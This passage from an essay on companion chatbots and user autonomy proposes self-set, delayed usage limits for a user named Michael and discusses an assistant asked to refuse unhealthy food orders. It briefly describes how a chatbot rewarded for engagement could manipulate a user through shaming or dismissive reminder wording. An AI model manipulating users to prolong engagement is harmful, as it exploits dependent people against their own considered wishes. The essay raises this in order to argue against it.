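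Before overruling anyone, the company can tell Michael how many hours he has talked this month, how that compares with the spring, and whether it earns more when he stays longer. It can ask him how much time he would like to spend, on a Saturday morning rather than at midnight in the middle of a conversation. Then it can offer him a limit that he sets himself and can lift after a delay. Most of the phone users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used limits like this without being paid to. Suppose Michael chooses two hours, with changes taking effect the next morning. If he asks for more at midnight, the chatbot reminds him of the limit and tells him how to change it, and he gets more time in the morning if he still wants it.

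The same idea helps with an example from Carroll and colleagues. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always refuses, she can never change her mind, but if it gives in at once, her first request was pointless. It could have asked her at the start how she would like to be able to change her mind. She might have chosen to wait a day, which is long enough for a craving to pass but doesn't bind her for years.

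The app can still influence Michael through the limit it suggests, which he will probably keep, and through the wording of its reminders, which can make him feel ashamed or make the limit sound silly. The company can reduce the danger by not rewarding the chatbot when he lifts the limit or stays longer. Michael may be so dependent that he lifts the limit every morning, but if he does so for a month, knowing the facts, the company should normally accept his decision. Stronger measures are easier to justify for children, or when someone's life is in danger.

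A limit also doesn't give Michael anyone else to talk to. If he has told the chatbot that he misses his old colleagues, it could offer to help him write to one of them, and if he has mentioned his mother, it could suggest that he phone her before she goes to bed.
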